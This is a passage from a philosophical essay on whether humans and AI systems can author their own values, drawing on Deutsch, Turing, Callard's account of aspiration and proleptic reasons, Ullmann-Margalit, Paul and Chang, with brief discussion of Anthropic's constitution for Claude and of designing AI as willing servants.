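In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch denies that people are optimisers. He contrasts them with chess programs, which have improved by confining their search more and more narrowly to moves likely to achieve an unchanging goal. A person playing chess can decide mid-game to make the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch thinks general intelligence consists of this ability to change goals, and that a program that had it would have no fixed, testable criterion of success. He grants that the quest for understanding is a search in an abstract sense, but says that nobody sets its objective beforehand. In his view, "objectives are ideas like any others", and thinkers create them during the search and keep improving them. The Decoder's article *Physicist David Deutsch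 argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

Deutsch does not reserve this ability for humans. He believes all thinking is computation, and that a machine with general intelligence would be a person with the same rights as anyone else. The Decoder reports that he was asked about a future AI that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem, and he agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. So he accepts that a machine could be like a person, though he denies that people resemble optimisers with fixed goals.

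Deutsch's account fits the earlier finding that an agent which changes its goals need not keep one standard throughout, but it does not refute the second step of the parity argument. He would say that a thinker can criticise any idea she relies on, but like Neurath's sailors, she has to rely on other ideas while she does so, and she did not invent the ideas she began with.

His view of prehistory makes the dependence on upbringing even clearer. He notes that people able to think made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He infers that their cultures suppressed new ideas so efficiently that everyone had the same aim in life, to avoid punishments and get rewards, and that adults had "in effect been reduced to AIs". This inference is speculative, because small populations and poor communication might also explain the slow progress. But if he is right, even a fully capable human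 mind chooses its motivations only if it grows up in a culture that allows this, and children don't choose the culture they grow up in.

Deutsch also expected that programmers could not create a general intelligence until they stopped training programs to meet testable objectives. The agents called Eko make this less certain, because they found things to do without a score even though developers had trained the agents' language model partly on tasks with measurable outcomes. It is hard to tell whether the agents were choosing motivations or continuing patterns from human writing.

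Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman distinguish organisms from algorithms in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). An organism must keep producing and repairing itself to exist, so some things are good or bad for it whether or not anyone observes it. They argue that it therefore has goals of its own and can discover new opportunities for action. A screwdriver, for example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance. An algorithm works within possibilities that somebody defined beforehand, so they conclude that it can neither find truly new uses nor set its own goals.

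They do identify a difference between the nurse, who will die if she stops eating, and the planner, to which nothing happens if it picks a slow route. But the nurse inherited the standard of staying alive, and an organism that set all its goals in order to survive would be more like the planner than like someone who risks her life for a patient. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, mentions a theory of this kind, on which a system is autonomous if its processes produce and maintain the boundary that makes it a single system. He remarks that someone would still have to work out how this technical sense relates to the one used in ethics. A bacterium meets the technical condition, but nobody thinks that it authors its values.

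The argument about uses is weaker still. No programmer can list every use of a screwdriver, but a program that learns does not need the list. Nobody told the Eko agents that a block could be part of a drawing or that they could juggle with a cube.

### Seeds planted by teaching

Ada Lovelace remarked that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing replied by questioning the contrast between inheriting and originating. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known general principles.

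A child who is taught fractions may prove a theorem thirty years later. The theorem depends on the teaching and on much else, but her teacher did not put it into her, and we still call it hers. This example counts against a reply Samuel might have made, that the seed contained everything that grew from it. Turing's question shows that an inherited beginning is not enough to establish a difference between human originality and a machine's, though it does not prove that there is no difference.

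Later in the same paper, Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He considered an objection that resembles the parity argument. A machine's rules describe how it will react whatever its history, so it seems that nothing it learns could change them. Turing answered that the rules that change during learning are lesser ones, meant to hold only temporarily, and he compared them to the United States Constitution. Americans can amend a standard such as their constitution while the laws of change that govern them, the laws of physics, stay the same.

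Wheeler discusses the philosopher Margaret Boden's proposal that autonomy is a matter of degree. A system is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose within it instead of coming from a designer, and the more it can reflect on and change them. The banker scores well on all three and the planner scores badly, but many intermediate cases are possible. Wheeler thinks full autonomy requires something else, a plan of life that is the agent's own and that it can revise in light of experience. He admits it is difficult to say what would make such a plan the agent's own.

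Anthropic published a constitution in 2026 describing the values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. It writes there that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and it hopes Claude can have the freedom that comes from acting in ways that are a coherent, rational and endorsed expression of who it is. This is mainly a structural account of ownership, and like Frankfurt's it has trouble with implanted approval. Anthropic recognises at least the evidential part of this problem. It does not treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right, because it trains Claude on it.

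The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AI systems came to have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A purely structural account could not explain why, since a willing servant endorses what it does. The comparison with children suggests a reason. Parents cannot avoid giving a child her first values, but if they raised her to want nothing except to look after them, most of us would think they had wronged her, even if she grew up to be glad of it. Deutsch says much the same about a general intelligence built so that it could not help playing chess. Parents who teach a child to be kind, and leave her free to ask why she should be, also shape her before she can agree to it, but few people would call that wrong.

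## How a person can come to hold a value she did not hold before

People continue to acquire values as adults. The banker began to care about nursing at forty, and others take up music, religion or cookery and come to build their lives around it. They usually describe this as something they worked at, not something that happened to them. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) calls this work aspiration, and explains why it looks impossible and how she thinks people manage it.

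### A dilemma about new values

Callard turns Galen Strawson's argument against ultimate responsibility into a dilemma about values. If a new value follows from values a person already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to and has created nothing. If it does not, she acquired it by accident or through outside influence, and acquiring it was not her doing.

Callard tests this on a person who discovers that something she values requires her to value something else. Suppose she values a close relationship with her teenage son, and this requires her to value football. If she has no opinion of football and takes it up for his sake, she has found a means to an end she already had. The case is harder if she has always despised football, because coming to love it would be a real change in her ends. Her discovery does not explain that change, because she could have kept despising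 football and settled for a more distant relationship with her son.

Perhaps she embraced football because she valued the relationship more than she disliked the game, or because a third value, such as family loyalty, decided the matter. In either case, the values she already had determined the outcome. Or perhaps those values favoured neither course and she embraced football on a whim. Then she has changed, but she did not make her new self, because it resulted from a whim.

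One could object that a person may take years to work out what her values require, and may end up feeling and acting quite differently. Callard accepts this but thinks it only moves the question to an earlier value. If the love of football grew out of love for her son, we can ask how she came to love her son, and the dilemma applies again. If we keep going back, we eventually reach a child too young to create anything.

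### Approving of oneself and working on oneself

On accounts like Frankfurt's, a person could create a value by reflecting on herself and deciding what to approve of. Suppose the banker has exactly three values: comfort (V1), independence (V2) and kindness (V3). She cannot test comfort just by asking whether it is valuable, because her answer will be influenced by the fact that she already values it. She can ask instead whether someone who valued only independence and kindness should value comfort too. But if the answer is no, she cannot conclude anything about what she herself should value, because she also values comfort.

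She could also look at all three values together and notice that comfort fits badly with kindness. Callard replies that this would only lead her to judge that she *ought* to care less about comfort. She would still care about it, because valuing involves feelings and motives as well as beliefs, and judging that one ought to feel something rarely produces the feeling.

The judgment might at least prompt her to change. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and one of her examples is a person who joins a gym for her health and hopes to acquire a taste for exercise. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) describes how she herself gave up vegetarianism because she valued hospitality and her relatives in Hungary kept serving her meat. She also set out to enjoy the meat, since she thought a good guest takes pleasure in what her hosts offer. Self-cultivation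 can change a person's habits and tastes, but it serves a value she already had, and one can ask where that value came from.

Joseph Raz thinks that people nevertheless create new reasons by committing themselves to things, much as they do by making promises. A father may be wrong to promise his son fireworks, because they are dangerous, but once he has promised, he may have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why the father made the promise. Either his earlier values led him to make it or nothing did, so the dilemma applies to the promise too.

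In 1991, newspapers reported that an investment banker had left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, when his parents discouraged him. The philosopher Jean Hampton used him as an example of what she called self-authorship. Callard points out that he had little to learn. He resisted social pressure and reclaimed a value he already had, so his story does not explain how anyone comes to value clowning. The banker who became a nurse would be like him if she had always wanted to be a nurse, but if she first had to find out what was good about nursing, her change needs another explanation.

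### Learning to love music

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. He does not yet care much for classical music, but perhaps a concert or a new friend's enthusiasm has given him a glimpse of it. He can tell that the music has more in it than he can hear, and he would like to hear it. This glimpse is enough to make his enrolment more than a whim, though he could not deduce from it that he should love music.

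A student in a music class cannot explain to his own satisfaction why he is taking it. If he says he is there for the value of music, he claims more appreciation than he has. Saying he is there for a good grade would also be inaccurate, because he would turn down any way of getting one that did not help him appreciate music. A classmate who cared only about the grade would happily take it without the music.

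Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a fuller reason he cannot yet state. She writes that such a reason has two faces (quoted in Katsafanas, 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*). The nearer face consists of things that appeal to him now, such as the grade or the chocolate he promises himself for sitting through a symphony. The farther face is the value of music as he will understand it if he succeeds. He knows his present reason is incomplete and acts on it partly to acquire a better one.

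The student relies on his teacher, but he has to do the appreciating himself, and he is not yet certain that he wants what she has to offer. Patients, by contrast, know they want a cure and can leave the medicine to a doctor. Over time the student relies less on his teacher's judgment. Callard recalls a teacher of her own who would stare at her while she spoke and then say, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, then find that she did have another sentence, and that the thought was her own, although she would not have had it without the teacher.

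The student is also answerable to the person he is trying to become. When he pinches himself to stay awake at a concert, he measures himself against someone who would not need to. Raz and Hampton give authority to the earlier self, whose commitments determine how the later self ought to be. Callard instead argues that the earlier self gets its authority from the later one.

Her way out of the dilemma is to let the earlier self's standards depend on the later self's. The dilemma rests on two requirements. The standards of one self must depend on those of the other, or the change is random, and the new self must have at least one value that does not depend on the old self's values, or nothing is new. These requirements conflict only if the later self must depend on the earlier one. A music student can meet both if his present efforts get their point from the love of music he will have later.

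Callard separates what causes a person's values to change from what sets the standard for judging the change, so her account does not require the future to cause the past. The student's present desires cause him to go to the class, and the class causes his later love of music, but his later understanding determines whether those earlier desires were good ones. Similarly, a translator's first draft leads to her final version, but she judges the draft by the final version.

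Callard also rejects a lesson often drawn from Neurath's boat, that people can only repair the selves they already have. Neurath's sailors have to stay on board while they work, but nothing prevents them from gradually turning a rowing boat into a warship or even an aeroplane. She contrasts their boat with Theseus's ship, which in the ancient puzzle is supposed to stay the same while its owners replace every plank.

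Bostrom's machine with the sealed envelope also works towards a goal it has not been shown. But it has an exact criterion, matching what is in the envelope, and lacks only the contents. Someone who makes a vague end definite is in a similar position. A person planning an entertaining evening, for example, knows why she is finishing her work early, even if she hasn't decided between the theatre and a party. The student knows less about her goal than this, and Callard says that, if pressed, such a student would admit to not really knowing why she was buying a bus pass to get to the class.

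### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He once detested running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, and he set out to make himself enjoy running itself. As it became easier, he lost one of his reasons against it. He also discovered pleasures he had not known about, such as persisting despite the pain. He had enough reason to run at every stage, and he gained more reasons as he went on.

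Katsafanas adds that people rarely understand their goals fully. A man arguing with a friend about who is at fault may not realise that he is jealous, but he still knows that he is arguing and roughly why. A student who can say only that music seems valuable, and that he would like to be able to explain why, has given an ordinary explanation of what he is doing.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard makes her student too ignorant. A student who partly grasps what is good about music can already act on that grasp. He could say that a piece he heard made him curious, or that his friends seem to get more out of music than he does. On Wolfson's reading, a proleptic reason is really two reasons, one the student has, such as the grade, and one he does not have yet. The partial grasp that was supposed to connect them plays no part. Wolfson also finds it strange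 that the student takes so little pleasure in music, and remarks that people falling in love do not have to force themselves to attend to each other.

The disagreement bears on premise 3 of the numbered argument, that an optimiser's only reasons are scores on the measure it already has. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that proleptic reasons are not internal, meaning that a person could not reach them by reasoning correctly from her current desires. If Callard is right, the student has a reason that does not come from his current desires, so a human counterpart of premise 3 is false of him. If Wolfson is right, the student's curiosity is one of his current desires, and his reason for taking the class starts from that desire like any other reason.

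The critics explain more simply why it makes sense to take the class, but the value acquired is still new on their account. Katsafanas's love of running did not follow from his wish to be outdoors and clear his mind, since he could have satisfied that wish while hating running. It was not an accident either, because he ran partly in order to acquire it. His old reasons explain why he ran, and the experience of running gave him a value that those reasons did not contain. The dilemma omits this possibility because it considers only values a person derives from those she already holds and values she acquires independently of them. Callard could answer that the last step, when running became enjoyable, merely happened to Katsafanas, but the same is true of her student when a symphony finally moves him.

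### A hidden wish to value well

Perhaps the student has had one standard from the start, a wish to value whatever is worth valuing. His love of music would then serve that wish, and aspiration would be self-cultivation after all. Callard compares two women, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content, while Anne aspires to appreciate music more, and Callard says that only Anne has a reason to take a class. Wolfson replies that Anne's dissatisfaction is a present motive, whatever its source. She may be curious about music. She may instead think that not liking music is a failing, in which case she mainly wants to improve herself, and stamp collecting or snail racing would have served that aim equally well if she had thought them as admirable.

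Some people who take up opera are probably like this. But a general wish to value well does not explain why Anne chooses music over astronomy. Callard finds the same gap in Schmidtz's account of Kate, who wanted a career and settled on surgery. If Kate picked surgery at random from the suitable careers, the choice was hardly her own work. If she picked it because it suited desires she already had, then surgery was a means to satisfy them. Callard's explanation is that Kate gradually came to see what was good about surgery.

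A wish to value what is worth valuing also makes a poor supplied objective. The planner can rank every route it generates by travel time without learning anything more. Anne can't use her wish to rank anything until she has some view of what is worth valuing, and she is still forming her views on music, among other things.

### What gives the later self its authority

The later self cannot have authority just because it comes later. Suppose one student learns to love music while another joins a cult and learns to love its leader. Each began with a faint idea of what he would come to love, relied on teachers and tried to live up to the person he hoped to become, and each now looks back with approval. If the later self's approval were enough, the cult member's devotion would have as much authority as the music lover's. We need a standard by which the first change is an improvement and the second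 is not, and the two later selves cannot supply it, because each would approve of its own change.

In her essay on education, Callard assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better, and she has argued elsewhere that her distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation applies only to changes for the better. She also denies that anyone could aspire to become a gangster, because she thinks a gangster's life has no value to learn. Wolfson calls this moralistic. He sees no obvious problem with counting omertà, the Mafia's code of silence, as a value, if a value is something that a person values and that structures how he sees the world.

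Wolfson's view seems right as a description of how people change, since a recruit could study older gangsters much as a music student studies musicians. But Callard needs the restriction for the later self to have authority, because a hardened gangster's approval gives a recruit no reason to become a gangster.

Because Callard restricts aspiration to what is worth valuing, the value seems to supply the authority and the later self seems unnecessary. She answers this objection with the example of a student who pinches herself to stay awake while listening to music. Pinching oneself is not in itself a way of appreciating music, and if anything is a sign of not appreciating it. It responds to the value of music only as a step towards proper listening, so we have to refer to the later self to make sense of what the student is doing.

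This explains how to interpret his behaviour, but it does not show that the later self makes his efforts worthwhile. The translator's final version may help us see what she was attempting in her draft. But we must judge both versions against the original text, and even a polished translation can be wrong.

Aspiration can therefore produce a new standard in the authority sense, if there is something worth appreciating and the person comes to appreciate it. Aspiration presupposes that value and a first glimpse of it. In a passage Wolfson quotes, Callard accepts that aspiration begins before the aspirant has any control over it. Aspiration also seems to depend on other people who already hold the value. Katsafanas notices that all of Callard's aspirants have models to copy, and that none of them tries to appreciate something nobody else values. The music student, for example, acquires a love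 of music that his teacher already had. The first person to value something had no such teacher, and might have come to value it much as Katsafanas discovered the pleasures of running.

### Decisions that change the person who makes them

Some changes of value seem to depend on a single decision. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that decision theory is like Newtonian physics in working for the middle-sized but not for the very small or the very large. Her big decisions include whether to marry, emigrate or have a child. She used the term "opting" for making such a decision, which foreseeably changes the core preferences by which a person would judge its result.

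One of her cases is a man who hesitates to have children because his friends became boring when they had theirs. He has a child, becomes boring in the same way and is happy. With some invented scores, his choice might look like this:

| Option | Score by his present preferences | Score by a parent's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Have no child | 8 | 3 |
| Have a child | 4 | 9 |

The answer depends on which preferences the person uses to score the options, as it did when the paperclip machine evaluated a switch to staples. The machine used the function it already had. Ullmann-Margalit thought it would be arbitrary for a person to favour either set of preferences. He could add up the rows, and the child would win by 13 to 11, but this assumes the two sets share a scale and deserve equal weight. She thought a choice can be irrational only if there is also a rational way to make it, so she did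 not conclude that opting is irrational.

On her view, the man acquires new standards in the replacement sense. His old and new standards have no authority over each other. She takes both sets of preferences as given and finds no third standpoint from which to compare them.

L. A. Paul adds in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the man cannot fill in the last column, because he can find out what being a parent is like for him only by becoming one. According to a 2021 article from Oxford University Press, she concludes that there may be no satisfactory reasons for such choices, at least on some common assumptions, including parts of standard decision theory.

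Paul suggests that one way to choose rationally is to decide whether one wants to discover what new preferences one would have. Callard objects that this reason is too general, since the wish to discover new preferences would be just as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child. Paul's suggestion also takes that wish as given. It could make having a child rational by a standard the man already holds, but it would not show that he has reason to hold himself to the values he acquires by becoming a parent.

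According to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard also rejects the assumption that deliberation about a change in one's values ends in a simple decision to be changed. She points out that people can learn a good deal about parenthood in advance, for example by babysitting or talking to parents. But Wolfson observes that having a child is not just more babysitting, and that a parent cannot drop out as a student can drop a class. Gradual learning explains the love of music better than it explains the love of a newborn child, which some parents say came to them all at once.

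### Commitments where reasons run out

Ruth Chang, in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), argues that people can create reasons by an act of will. She distinguishes these from given reasons, which a person has regardless of what she wills. Suppose the banker's given reasons do not settle whether she should nurse or teach. The two careers may still not be exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for teachers would settle the choice, and it might not. Chang calls such options "on a par". On her view, the banker can then commit herself to nursing by putting her will behind some feature of it, such as closeness to patients, and so give herself a reason she did not have before. The Raiffas could have answered their question about the weight of culture in the same way, by committing themselves to a life in which it counted for more.

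If Chang is right, a commitment produces a new standard in the authority sense. The banker has reason to answer to it, and it is her own because she willed it. Chang assumes that the will can create reasons, and that the person already has given reasons which leave the choice open. A person could not make paperclips her purpose in this way if her given reasons were clearly against it.

Pinkard's paradox about self-given law threatens this account too, since the banker's commitment looks arbitrary if she has no reason to make it. Chang can reply that the given reasons have already excluded the bad options, so the banker needs no further reason to commit to one of the rest. This makes the commitment permissible, but someone who picked nursing by tossing a coin would also have chosen permissibly. Chang adds that the banker puts herself behind nursing, which the coin-tosser need not do.

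Callard criticises a similar proposal by Michael Bratman, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between staying with his mother and fighting for his country. She argues that even if his values leave the choice open and he settles it by devoting himself to his mother, he must already have cared about her. His decision therefore develops a value he had rather than creating one. This seems right about values, but the rule that his mother comes before his country is still a standard he did not have before. The banker's commitment to nursing would be new in the same way. But to make it, she must already have seen some good in nursing, whereas Callard's student at first saw none in music.
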